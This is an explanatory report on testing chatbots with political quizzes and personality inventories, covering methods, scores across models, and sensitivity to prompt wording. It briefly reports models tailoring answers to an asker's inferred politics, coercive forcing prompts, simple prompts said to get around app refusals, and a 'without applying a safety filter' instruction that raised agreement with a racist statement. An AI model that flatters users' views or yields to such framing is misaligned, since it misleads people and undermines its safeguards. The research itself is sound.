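# Political and personality tests on chatbots: whether they reveal stable bias, and whether it shrinks as models grow

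## What are these tests, and why are they given to chatbots?

Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers and journalists have given chatbots questionnaires meant for people and treated the scores as measures of the chatbot's politics or personality. These include online political quizzes, voting-advice tools, opinion-poll questions and personality inventories. Researchers disagree about whether the scores reflect anything stable in the chatbot, and about whether any political bias fades as models get larger.

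In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test (PCT), a popular web quiz, to GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the early ChatGPT. One statement was that sex outside marriage is usually immoral. The prompt asked for the model's "view", listed four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and said that the person asking would lose their job if the model didn't pick one. GPT-3.5 disagreed. The quiz converts the 62 answers into an economic score and a social score, each between -10 and +10, and plots them as a point on a chart. When the prompt told GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, it scored -3.2 on economics, which is left of centre, and -4.4 on the social scale, which is libertarian. But when the researchers asked for its "thoughts" on sex outside marriage instead of its "view", GPT-3.5 agreed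 that it was usually immoral.

### Why anyone does this

Researchers usually give chatbots these tests because they worry about the chatbots' influence. People increasingly get public information from chatbots, and *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the think tank Brookings, cites research in which people clicked fewer search results when an AI summary appeared above the results. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) adds that users can catch an invented fact by looking it up but can't detect a slant that way. Governments care too, and a Trump administration executive order limits federal purchases to models that show "ideological neutrality".

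Quizzes are an easy way to look for bias in chatbots because the questions are already written and the score is a number that anyone can compare across models and with their own. Maxim Lott, a television producer, runs a public website that repeatedly gives the main chatbots the PCT. He explains in *About TrackingAI* that he does this because anyone should be able to see a chatbot's current opinions and biases. In *Frequently Asked Questions*, he writes that he chose the PCT because it is widely known and its questions have not changed for decades, which makes it easy to follow scores over time.

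Hardly anybody asks a chatbot test questions like these. People ask for essays, summaries and advice, and Röttger and colleagues based their critique of the tests on that difference. Brookings called the quizzes an imperfect proxy that oversimplifies complicated beliefs, but still gave them to seven chatbots.

### The questionnaires

The Political Compass Test (PCT) dates from 2001. Its statements cover the economy, personal values, wider society, religion, sex, and the respondent's country and the world. Typical statements are "the freer the market, the freer the people" and "all authority should be questioned", and there is no neutral answer option. The makers, The Political Compass, hold that left and right essentially measure economics, so other views need a separate social scale. They also say the test suits all democracies. They keep the scoring formula private, but outsiders have closely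 reconstructed it from test submissions.

Other quizzes use more axes than the PCT. 8 Values has 70 statements and four axes: economic, diplomatic, civil and societal. SapplyValues has 46 statements and three axes. It measures how much authority a person thinks the state should have separately from how progressive their cultural views are, while the PCT combines the two on one social scale. Unlike the PCT, both newer quizzes allow a neutral answer. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave all three quizzes to 26 models in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*.

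Germany's Wahl-O-Mat works differently, because it compares the respondent with real parties. The Federal Agency for Civic Education publishes a new edition before every major election, and the 2025 one drew more than nine million users in its first day. It has 38 statements, and the parties have officially answered each of them with yes, neutral or no. If those answers count as 0, 1 and 2, the match between a party and a respondent is

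match = (1/38) × Σ (1 − |party's answer − respondent's answer| / 2)

The website gives two points when the chatbot and a party share a position, one when exactly one of them is neutral, and none when they take opposite positions, for a maximum of 76. A chatbot that shares a party's position on 20 statements, differs by one neutral answer on 10 and opposes the party on 8 therefore gets 50 points, a match of 66%. Such a result applies to one country and one election, which makes it both narrower than a PCT score and easier to interpret.

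Opinion-poll questions have an advantage over the quizzes because large samples of people have already answered them. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) compares a model's answers with those that Republicans and Democrats gave in American panels that the Pew Research Center surveyed between 2017 and 2021. Pew also offers a 16-question typology quiz, which sorts people along a line from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative".

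For personality, researchers mostly use inventories of the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues adapted 120 such items for language models. The prompt gives the model a description of itself, such as "You love to help others", and five options from "very accurate" (5 points) to "very inaccurate" (1 point). The trait score is the average over all items for that trait. Some items, such as "have difficulty imagining things" for openness, are reverse-keyed, so agreeing with them lowers the score. These items are included to catch a respondent who agrees with everything. If a trait has equal numbers of ordinary and reversed items, such a respondent gets 5 on half of them and 1 on the rest, which gives an average-looking score of 3.

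Tests modeled on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator assign people one of sixteen four-letter types, with each letter marking one side of a pair such as introvert or extravert. They are popular in workplaces and online, but personality psychologists rate them well below the Big Five. Most people score near the middle of each scale, so splitting it at the midpoint gives different letters to people with nearly the same score, and someone who retakes the test a few weeks later can easily get a different type. A chatbot's four-letter type has the same weakness, in addition to any problems specific to testing chatbots.

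### What is answering

The chatbots that take these tests are language models, programs that developers train to predict text. In the first stage of training, developers feed the model an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web. The model repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, to improve later predictions. The result is a base model. It will continue either a trade-union leaflet or a libertarian blog post in the style of the original, so it is hard to say what its own opinion would be.

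Post-training turns a language model into an assistant. Developers train the model further on example answers. People then compare or grade its replies, and more training makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. A political lean could enter at either stage, through who wrote the text or what the raters liked. Röttger and colleagues make the best case for testing an assistant. They argue that post-training gives a model default positions and behaviour, so there is, in principle, something for a test to measure.

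It is less clear whether a model counts as one respondent. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), Sühr, Samadi and colleagues ask whether GPT-4 is an individual whose answers vary a little, or a population from which each prompt draws a different member. Researchers have treated models both ways, and the choice determines whether ten runs of a questionnaire are like testing one person ten times or ten people once each.

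### Three ways to get an answer

A researcher can avoid written answers altogether and read the model's probabilities. Before it writes anything, a language model assigns a score to every possible next piece of text. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, end the prompt where the answer letter should come, take the scores z of the four permitted letters and discard all the others. They then convert the four into probabilities with the standard formula

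p(A) = exp(z_A) / (exp(z_A) + exp(z_B) + exp(z_C) + exp(z_D))

and likewise for B, C and D. This is exact and repeatable, and it shows how close the call was: 51% for "agree" and 49% for "disagree" is a different finding from 99% and 1%. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes a similar procedure that averages over two orders of the options, agree-first and disagree-first, keeps the likeliest answer and enters it on the PCT website. The method has a blind spot, though. The four probabilities add up to 100% even if the model, left alone, would almost certainly have started a sentence about having no political opinions. It also needs access to the scores, which companies do not always give.

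Forced choice is the most common method, and it works on any chatbot. The prompt lists the options, and the model must choose one. Sakhawat and colleagues allowed only four codes, from "sd" for strongly disagree to "sa" for strongly agree, and told the model that the test was not about its personal beliefs. They ran each quiz ten times per model. The prompt that Exler and colleagues used for the Wahl-O-Mat included the order "Never explain yourself!" Chatbots often still decline, and each team handles this differently. Brookings repeated the demand up to five times. Lott asks up to ten times, and if the chatbot keeps refusing, he scores its most recent earlier answer and marks the refusal on the site. These details determine what goes into the score when a model would otherwise decline to answer.

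The remaining option is to let the model write freely and judge the text afterwards. Röttger and colleagues asked for texts such as a blog post on a PCT statement, and had GPT-4 label each one as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. Two of the researchers also labelled 200 of the texts themselves, and GPT-4's labels matched theirs in at least 99% of cases. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) has three models vote on whether each reply is liberal or conservative, then subtracts the conservative share from the liberal share. Open-ended answers are closer to what users see, but the results also depend on a second model's judgement, and it is harder to judge whether a text is liberal or conservative than whether it is for or against a statement.

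Debevc and colleagues also tried a mixed format, in which the model writes its answer first and then picks the letter that fits it. In one example, the model agrees with a statement about economic globalisation, arguing that globalisation has often enriched multinationals at the expense of local workers, and then chooses an option. When both the text and the letter were clear, they matched 95% of the time overall, but only 75% for the smallest model.

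### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if it gives the same result when someone repeats or rewords it. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilos, then 64, then 73 for the same person within a minute is unreliable, so a single reading from it is not much use. A simple way to check reliability with a chatbot is to ask the identical question again. A stricter check changes a detail that should not affect the answer, such as replacing "view" with "thoughts".

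Validity is the extent to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. A test can be reliable, giving consistent results, without being valid. A written exam on road signs may give a learner the same mark every time without showing whether he can park the car. Similarly, a chatbot could score the same on a personality inventory every week without the inventory measuring anything like personality.

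Psychologists validate a new test on people, for instance by checking that it agrees with older tests of the same trait and does not merely duplicate a test of some other trait. A test validated on one group may not be valid for another. Sühr and colleagues explain that validity carries over under a condition called measurement invariance, which means that respondents with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. In symbols, F(x | w, v) = F(x | w), where F is the distribution of answers x, w is the level of the trait and v is the group. Researchers routinely check this before they use a questionnaire on a new human population, but they usually skip the check when they give one to a language model, even though language models differ from people much more than human populations differ from each other.

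### Consistent, lopsided, unfair

In public debate, people often treat three questions as one: whether a model answers consistently, whether its answers favour one side, and whether this harms anyone.

Whether a model answers consistently, whether it leans, and whether the lean does harm are separate questions. In this report, a lean means a systematic difference in how a model treats positions of the political left and right. Debevc and colleagues point out that a program guessing at random would land, on average, at the exact centre of the PCT chart, but it should not be called a moderate. A model can also answer consistently on the left, or on the right. Even a large and steady lean on a quiz doesn't settle whether the model does harm. The same model might write equally good campaign speeches for both parties, in which case it is hard to say who is harmed. If it gives one party's supporters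 worse help, the complaint is serious whatever its quiz score. Deciding which leans are unfair also requires some idea of what neutral treatment would be, and people hold several that conflict.

### Does size help?

The dispute over scale, meaning the number of a model's parameters or the amount of text it is trained on, began before ChatGPT. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their co-authors argued that a larger web dataset does not guarantee more diverse viewpoints, because collecting more text in the same way mostly adds writing by the same kinds of people. People who write on the web are not a cross-section of humanity, and harassment drives some of them off the big sites. Developers then filter the text with crude word lists, which can remove writing by marginalised groups along with the pornography they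 are meant to catch.

Pollsters know that a bigger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct a skew in who gets sampled. In 1936, for example, the American magazine *Literary Digest* gathered more than two million straw votes and predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose the presidential election. He won 46 of 48 states.

Others expected larger models to do better. More training data might include writers missing from a smaller collection, and a more capable model might present both sides of a dispute better. Röttger and colleagues thought it plausible that future models, after more thorough post-training, would contradict themselves less. Jiang and colleagues reported that more capable models answered the items for a given trait more consistently. But in their own figures Alpaca, with 7 billion parameters, was more consistent on all five traits than GPT-3.5, which they list at 175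 billion, so parameter count alone can hardly explain the results.

Both of these expectations concern consistency, whereas Bender and her co-authors were writing about whose views the training text contains. A larger model could well answer more consistently and keep its lean. The lean might even become easier to see, because consistent answers add up instead of cancelling out near the middle of the chart, as erratic ones do.

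## Where do chatbots land on political tests?

On most political tests, most chatbots score left of centre on economics and libertarian on social questions. Researchers reported this within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and later teams found the same pattern with other quizzes, other countries' parties and newer models. The best-known exception is Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, though some versions of it fit the pattern.

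### The first results

Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023), in *The political ideology of conversational AI*, gave ChatGPT 630 prompts covering 130 statements from the Political Compass Test (PCT), the Wahl-O-Mat for Germany's 2021 election and the StemWijzer, a similar Dutch tool. ChatGPT's answers favored legal abortion and higher taxes on air traffic. Among German parties, they matched the Greens most closely, at 72%, then the Socialists at 67%, and the Nationalists least, at 38%. The Greens were also the closest match in the Netherlands, at 47%. In their list of early results, Röttger and colleagues report ChatGPT's PCT scores as about -7 on the economic axis and -5 on the social axis.

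Hartmann and his co-authors then repeated the German test, reversed the order of the statements, changed the formality of the wording, negated the statements and translated them. The Greens came first or tied for first every time. The scores were less steady. In an exact repeat, the Greens fell from 72% to 66% and the Nationalists rose from 38% to 45%.

They also compared ChatGPT with German voters. To do so they turned each party's match score A into a share of an imaginary vote:

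p(i) = A_i / Σ A_j

By this measure, ChatGPT favoured the Socialists by 13.7 percentage points more than the electorate did. Most of that gap comes from the formula, which would assign each party 16.7% for a respondent who matched all six equally well. Because the Socialists won about 5% of the vote, that respondent would seem to favour them by more than 11 points. The ranking of the parties is much better evidence of a lean than this comparison.

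### The same lean on other tests

In 2024 David Rozado gave eleven political tests to 24 models and found mostly left-of-centre answers, according to *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026). Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel tested six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. All six leaned left on the Political Compass Test, the Pew typology quiz and 1,540 Pew survey questions.

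The survey questions best show how large the lean is. Törnberg and Schimmel found the models' answers closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 57–63% of all questions, where an even-handed model would be near 50%. On the 293 questions that divided the parties most, the figure rose to 75–82%. The models gave these answers when the person asking stated no political identity, and their answers change a lot when that person claims to be a conservative.

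Results on German party politics are similar. In *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Kurtulus and Kruspe used the Wahl-O-Mat for the 2025 election and counted only identical answers as agreement. Asked in German, GPT-3.5 agreed with the Greens on 84% of statements, the Social Democrats on 76%, the Christian Democrats on 45% and the far-right AfD on 26%. The small gap between the top two suggests a general political lean more than a preference for one party.

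The pattern also held when Debevc and colleagues averaged the PCT scores of eight Gemma and Qwen models over 300 versions of the test in 14 languages. Most models still came out libertarian-left, although their scores varied considerably between versions.

### Twenty-six models on three quizzes

Sakhawat and colleagues placed 25 of their 26 models in the libertarian-left quadrant of the PCT. The median scores were about -3.8 on the economic axis and -4.3 on the social axis, but the models differed a good deal, as this selection of ten-run averages shows.

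| Model | PCT economic | PCT social | SapplyValues authority | SapplyValues progressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | -6.5 | -7.8 | +1.3 | +7.4 |
| GPT-5 | -5.4 | -6.1 | +1.7 | +5.2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | -4.6 | -5.5 | +1.4 | +3.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | -3.8 | -4.3 | +1.0 | +3.0 |
| Command R | -1.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 | +2.7 |
| Grok 4 | -0.4 | -5.8 | -4.4 | +5.9 |

Each model gave much the same result every time. Over ten runs, the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically stray from their average, was below one point for every model on both PCT axes. Differences between models accounted for 90% of the variation in economic scores and 95% in social scores, so little of it came from chance differences between runs.

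The team also tried ten wordings of the question, such as "What is your opinion" and "What are your thoughts", on seven models. Wording explained 1% or less of the variation in PCT scores. That share depends partly on which models were tested, because it shrinks as the models' scores get further apart. Grok 4.1 Fast scored +3.0 on economics, while the other six ranged from -2.5 to -6.3. All ten versions kept the same answer format, which can matter more than the wording.

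The models' economic scores on the three quizzes were closely correlated, at 0.91 to 0.92 (1 is a perfect correlation, 0 is none). But the PCT's social axis had a correlation of only 0.03 with the authority axis on SapplyValues, compared with 0.72 for that quiz's measure of cultural progressivism (0.64 in another calculation in the same paper). GPT-5 and Grok 4, for example, have nearly the same PCT social score but are six points apart on authority. Of the 26 models, 21 landed slightly on the pro-authority side of SapplyValues, so "libertarian" may be the wrong word for them.

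SapplyValues may not be the quiz to trust here, however. The liberty-authority axis in 8 Values correlates well with the PCT's social axis (0.74) but poorly with the SapplyValues one (-0.19). Yet the 8 Values axis also rises and falls with that quiz's measure of progressivism, so it may have the same fault as the PCT. A strongly negative social score on the PCT is therefore good evidence that a model gives culturally progressive answers, but weak evidence that it favours a less powerful state.

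### Voting on real motions

All these quizzes contain a few dozen statements that somebody picked. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) instead used motions that parliaments had voted on: 2,701 from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They cut the introductions, which often argue for the motion, and told the model to answer only "for" or "against", with abstention allowed on the Spanish motions. They could then compare the model's votes with those of each party.

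In all three countries the models voted most often with left-wing and green parties and least often with parties on the right: the far-right PVV and FvD in the Netherlands, the Conservatives and the Progress Party in Norway, and the PP and Vox in Spain. A tendency to answer "for" may distort these results, because it raises a model's agreement with whichever parties support the most motions, and simple agreement scores don't correct for this.

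The researchers also placed models and parties on one map using the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties on economics and on a cultural scale from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist. They fitted a regression that predicts the parties' expert ratings from their votes, then applied it to the models' votes. When they tested the method by leaving out one party at a time, the predictions captured 81–97% of the variation in the ratings.

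The map only partly supports the usual picture. In Norway, the models were close to the progressive parties on both scales, and in Spain they were between the moderate left and the centre. But in the Netherlands they scored about 5 to 6 on the cultural scale, near the Christian Democrats, while the progressive parties scored 1 to 2. On the economic scale, they were no further left than the centre-left.

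In a further test, Chen and colleagues told the model which party had proposed a motion, changing the name while keeping the text. They measured the effect as

bias = 100% × (1/n) × Σ (vote with party named − vote with no party named)

where "for" counts as 1, "against" as 0, and n is the number of motions. If a model backs 600 of 1,000 motions unlabelled and 500 once they carry a party's name, that party's score is -10%. Right-wing parties drew the clearest negative scores from most models, especially GPT-4o mini. This is harder to put down to a habit of saying "for", since the motions are the same in both conditions.

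The team checked the effect of paraphrasing by rewording the voting instruction in the Dutch and Norwegian tests, for instance by replacing "for" and "against" with "support" and "oppose" or by reversing the options. Smaller models changed some votes and the GPT models changed very few, and the overall pattern remained. The motions kept their original wording, so the check doesn't show whether rephrasing them would change the votes. The models were also old or small: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and open models with up to 9 billion parameters.

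*Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to predict how individual members of the European Parliament had voted. Predictions were more accurate for left-leaning and centrist groups. This could reflect the models' information about those groups as much as any bias in their favor.

### Left of what?

A score of zero on the PCT means that a respondent's answers cancel out under the scoring rules, not that the respondent holds the average voter's position. Debevc and colleagues point out that public opinion differs between countries and has changed since the test's statements were written. Some of the statements are also extreme, such as "our race has many superior qualities" and the claim that people with serious inheritable disabilities should not be allowed to reproduce. Many people with conventional views would reject both, which would move their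 scores away from the authoritarian end.

Random guessing gives an average score of zero, but a single run can score well above or below that. In the reconstruction by Debevc and colleagues, only 18 statements count towards the economic score and 43 towards the social one, and each economic statement carries more weight. Random answers therefore have a standard deviation of about 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis. A single economic score of -1.5 is very weak evidence of a political leaning, whereas -4 or -5 is unlikely to occur by chance. Grok 4's average of -0.4 is close to the centre, but its standard deviation over ten runs was only 0.4, far too small for random guessing. It gave a consistent mixture of left-wing and right-wing answers.

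The neutral point is 0 on SapplyValues and 50 on 8 Values, the score a person gets by answering "neutral" throughout. The Wahl-O-Mat has no centre, only distances from parties. Pew Research Center (2012) did tie its party quiz to the public, by centring the scales on the average registered voter in the United States, but zero on those scales describes only American voters in 2012.

How biased a model appears can depend on what it is compared with. Before Sweden's 2026 election, a team led from Chalmers University of Technology had six models write just over 148,000 texts on 107 political issues, including opinion pieces and social media posts, and compared their stances with those of the Swedish parties. The university's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that five of the six usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics and favoured no party.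 The sixth, Grok, deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. These results may differ from those of the quizzes partly because the writing tasks allowed neutral answers. But a model can also be moderate by Swedish standards and still answer more like a Democrat than a Republican.

### The exceptions

A few models departed from the pattern before Grok did. *POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025) placed Cohere's Command slightly right of centre and slightly authoritarian on a political compass (1.4 and 1.1), and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 at 0.4 and 2.4. Later models from most companies were further left and more liberal. Of the 26 models Sakhawat and colleagues tested, only Command R, a later Cohere model, fell outside the libertarian-left quadrant, and it was barely outside.

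Grok's results matter more because, as Kurtulus and Kruspe note, xAI's leaders said they aimed to make it less "woke". Yet in Kurtulus and Kruspe's Wahl-O-Mat test, Grok 3 mini, asked in English, agreed with the Greens on 66% of statements and with the AfD on 11%. Grok 4 was just left of zero on the PCT and just right of it on the other two quizzes. Grok 4.1 Fast was clearly to the right on economics but scored -5.6 on the PCT's social axis.

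Longer tests don't settle where Grok lands. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through role-play conversations and scored them from -100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged -7.8, but its results varied so much between scenarios that the difference from zero was not statistically significant. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) examined which arguments models raise and develop in free text. It found Grok 4 libertarian-left like the other seven models, though nearest to the baseline on economics. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) rightly calls the evidence on Grok mixed, and some of the disagreement must come from comparing different versions.

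Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the 2026 American midterm elections and required them to name one candidate. Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%, according to Dmytro Syzov (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*. The researchers queried both models through the interface for software developers. The consumer apps declined to answer, so OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Parikh replied that simple prompts could get around the refusals and produced largely the same recommendations.

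Web searches strongly influenced Grok's choices. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok drew partly on conservative sources, and that without web access it refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases. The 92% therefore reflects both the model and the pages it looked up, whereas a quiz score usually reflects the model alone. Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) reports that chatbots mostly avoided recommending a party before Spain's general election, and that Grok and ChatGPT were the most likely to express a preference.

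## How much of a political score comes from the way the test is given?

Most chatbots score as libertarian-left on many tests, but their exact position depends heavily on how the researcher asks the questions. The standard critique is by Röttger and colleagues, who found 12 earlier studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers every time. Only three tested robustness in any way beyond repeating the same prompt, and all 12 used some version of GPT-3.5.

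### Making the model choose

To test the effect of forcing a choice, Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the 62 statements with the usual four options but did not tell them to pick one. Both versions of GPT-4, one version of GPT-3.5 and a small open model called Zephyr never chose an option, and the other version of GPT-3.5 did so only once. The three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 chose an option for between 6.5% and 45.2% of the statements. Even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave no usable answer to about a quarter of them.

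The researchers then read 100 of the unusable answers. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it could not have opinions. Only 6 were refusals, while 63 gave arguments for both sides and 22 argued for one side. Seeing merit on both sides is a reasonable response to many political statements, but the PCT doesn't offer it as an option.

Next the team added increasingly forceful orders to choose an answer. The mildest asked for the label only, and the harshest said that the person asking would lose their job and that their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 produced usable answers at least 81% of the time, while GPT-4 rarely did under any of the orders. Llama 2 followed the plain orders but mostly stopped choosing once the prompt mentioned bad consequences. The same forcing prompt can therefore produce a full set of answers from one model and almost none from another, which makes it hard to compare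 them fairly.

*The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that the left lean in earlier studies may come from the forced-choice format. Its prompts were the beginnings of sentences, which could be completed in any way, and the model typically responded with a balanced list of views.

This is a good reason not to treat a forced answer as a hidden conviction, but it doesn't explain why the forced answers lean left. A model with no tendency either way should pick left-wing and right-wing answers about equally often. One possible explanation is that models pick the milder answer when forced to choose, and rejecting the PCT's harshest statements counts as libertarian.

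### The same statement in other words

Röttger and colleagues tested the effect of wording on the two models that had given the most usable answers, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. They kept the statements, the options and the threat about the job, and changed only the opening question, in ten ways. When asked for its "perspective", Mistral scored -3.6 on the economic axis and -5.2 on the social axis. When asked how it "perceives" the statements, it scored -6.0 and -3.5. GPT-3.5 scored -1.5 and -1.9 with "perceives", and -3.2 and -4.4 when told to "state" its opinion.

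Each of these moves is a straight-line distance of about three points on the chart, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump as the makers of the PCT placed them before the 2020 election. Across the ten wordings, Mistral gave contradictory answers to 14 of the 62 statements and GPT-3.5 to 23, but both models always scored in the libertarian-left quadrant.

The two models also wrote short texts about each statement, such as blog posts or opinion pieces, after being told to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed with them in its texts. Mistral did the same with 23 statements. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement.

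The one-way change looks more like response bias than unstable political views, which should have moved some answers in each direction. The multiple-choice format may encourage agreement, writing an opinion piece may encourage disagreement, or both may be true. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites earlier evidence that language models tend to answer affirmatively, which can distort answers to agree/disagree questions. The bias still has political effects. About two-thirds of the changes on economic statements moved the answer to the right, so these models looked more left-wing on economics in the quiz than in their own prose. Most changes on social statements moved the answer towards the libertarian end.

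Wording mattered in the free texts too. When asked for different kinds of text, Mistral contradicted itself on 10 statements and GPT-3.5 on 13. Their answers were slightly more consistent than in multiple choice, but Röttger and colleagues thought this might be because the models tended to disagree with whatever statement they wrote about.

### From answers to coordinates

Some of the noise comes from the quiz itself. To study this, Debevc and colleagues reconstructed the quiz's private scoring rule. They filled in the quiz on its website 372 times with random answers and recorded the scores. They then fitted a linear model, in which each answer adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, to 322 of the answer sheets. On the 50 sheets they had held back, the linear model's typical error was about 0.003 points.

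One of the 62 statements, on restricting multinationals that create monopolies, does not count towards either score. The researchers confirmed this by trying all four answers on the website and finding that the score did not change. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) uses an earlier reconstruction that counts 17 economic and 45 social statements, nearly the same as the 18 and 43 here.

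| | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that count | 18 | 43 |
| Average move between a statement's extreme answers | 1.11 points | 0.47 points |
| Variance of the score under random answering | 3.91 | 1.54 |
| Standard deviation | 2.0 points | 1.2 points |
| Random runs more than 2 points from the centre | about 31% | about 11% |
| Score for always picking the first option | 0 | +4.36 |

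Both axes are 20 points long, and the weights roughly add up to that: 18 × 1.11 is 20.0 and 43 × 0.47 is 20.2. The economic axis is noisier because fewer statements share the 20 points. If n equally weighted statements share them, the variance that each one contributes is proportional to (20/n)², and together they give

n × (20/n)² = 400/n

By this rule, the economic variance should be about 2.4 times (43/18) the social variance. With the actual weights, it is 2.5 times as large.

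The last two rows of the table describe different problems. A model that guesses has about a one-in-four chance of landing in the libertarian-left quadrant. If random scores roughly follow a bell curve, it also lands more than two points left or right of centre in about one run in three. Averaging repeated runs makes scores that far from centre much less likely, because the standard deviation falls from 2.0 points for one random run to about 0.6 (2.0/√10) for the average of ten.

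Repeating the test doesn't correct for a model's answering habits. A model that always picks the first option gets the same score every time, and it looks both reliable and strongly authoritarian. That score follows from how the test's makers wrote the statements. Agreement is the left-wing answer to nine economic statements and the right-wing answer to the other nine, so the effects of a constant answer cancel out. On the social statements, the same constant answer is authoritarian for 31 and libertarian for 12, which leaves 19 that don't cancel. Each of these moves the score about half of 0.47 from the centre, so the total should be about 4.5, close to the 4.36 in the table.

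Debevc and colleagues take the first option to be "strongly disagree", but the plus sign fits "strongly agree" better, because agreement is the authoritarian answer to most of the social statements, including those on racial superiority and one-party rule. If the first option is "strongly agree", a model that rejected every statement would land near (0, -4.4). Its social score would be very close to the median of -4.3 that Sakhawat and colleagues found for 26 models.

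Rejecting every statement can't be the whole explanation, because that would give an economic score of zero, and the median was -3.8. But a slight tendency to disagree could make models look more libertarian than the content of their answers warrants. All seven models that Gurgurov and colleagues tested disagreed slightly more often than they agreed.

### Three hundred versions of one test

To cancel out a model's habit of picking the same label or line, Debevc and colleagues used four versions of the answer list. The first has the normal order, the second reverses the answers, the third reverses the letters or numbers in front of them, and the fourth reverses both. A model that always picks "A" then chooses "strongly disagree" in two versions and "strongly agree" in the other two, so its average score is zero. A model that always picks the first line also averages zero. The method can't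 correct for a model that agrees with everything, because such a model responds to the word "agree" and not to its place in the list.

Besides the reversal, they varied the language (14 in all), the introduction, the wording and layout of the instruction, and the style of the answer labels. In some tests they also gave the model a political role. With a role included, there are 134,400 possible combinations. The team drew 300 for each condition by Latin hypercube sampling, which makes every setting of each factor appear about equally often, so each language came up about 21 times. They scored the eight models from the probabilities of the four answers, so the scores did not depend on a randomly sampled answer.

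Language was among the largest influences, often shifting a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, which is less than the shift from changing one economic answer from one extreme to the other. The shifts followed no simple pattern, and Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian could move a score about as much as French or German. The researchers think the shifts come mainly from translation and from how models process different languages, not from separate political views in each language.

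Gurgurov and colleagues found bigger differences between languages in some models. They tested 14 languages and compared all 91 pairs. For Aya-Expanse 32B, a multilingual model from Cohere, scores on the social axis differed significantly in 53 pairs. The smaller Aya-Expanse 8B scored well inside the authoritarian-right quadrant in Turkish. The researchers numbered the options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so part of these gaps may come from models picking certain positions in the list more often in some languages than in others.

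Debevc and colleagues found that the wording of the instruction, the order of the options and the answer labels also had measurable effects on nearly every model. But with thousands of test versions per model, even a trivial effect is statistically significant, so the size of an effect matters more than its significance. Putting the options before the question always had a smaller effect than changing the language. Compressing the larger models to save memory made hardly any difference.

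One introduction, which told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter", had a much stronger effect. When the model wrote an answer before choosing, this introduction moved the social score towards the authoritarian end in all 12 model variants, by 0.6 to 3.1 points. When the model was given no political role, its agreement with the statement on racial superiority rose by an average of 1.3 steps on the four-step answer scale. Few researchers would use such a sentence by accident, but many prompts in this field include instructions that discourage the model from objecting.

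Running the same prompt repeatedly can give a false impression of stability. Debevc and colleagues split the variance of a score C into two parts, where s is the version of the test:

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

A model's answers can vary when the same version of the test is repeated, and its average score can also change from one version to another. The balance between these two kinds of variation depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word.

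Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 51% and "disagree" 49%. At a normal temperature, it will give each answer about half the time, so repeating the question will show that the two are nearly tied. At temperature zero, it always picks the likelier answer, so it will agree every time until a small change in wording makes "disagree" likelier, and then it will disagree every time. For the larger models, lowering the temperature left the total variation about the same, but more of it came from changes in wording and less from repeating the same question. Röttger and colleagues ran their tests at temperature zero, so some of the contradictions they counted may have been near-ties like this rather than firm answers in both directions.

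### Writing or reasoning first

Debevc and colleagues also let the models write an answer in English before picking an option. Compared with direct choice, the scores moved 0.65 points to the left and 0.72 points towards the libertarian end. Both shifts are uncertain because the models differed and only 12 prompts per model matched exactly between the two set-ups. When the models reasoned at length before answering, their scores were 1.91 points further left on economics and 1.54 points more libertarian on the social axis than with direct choice.

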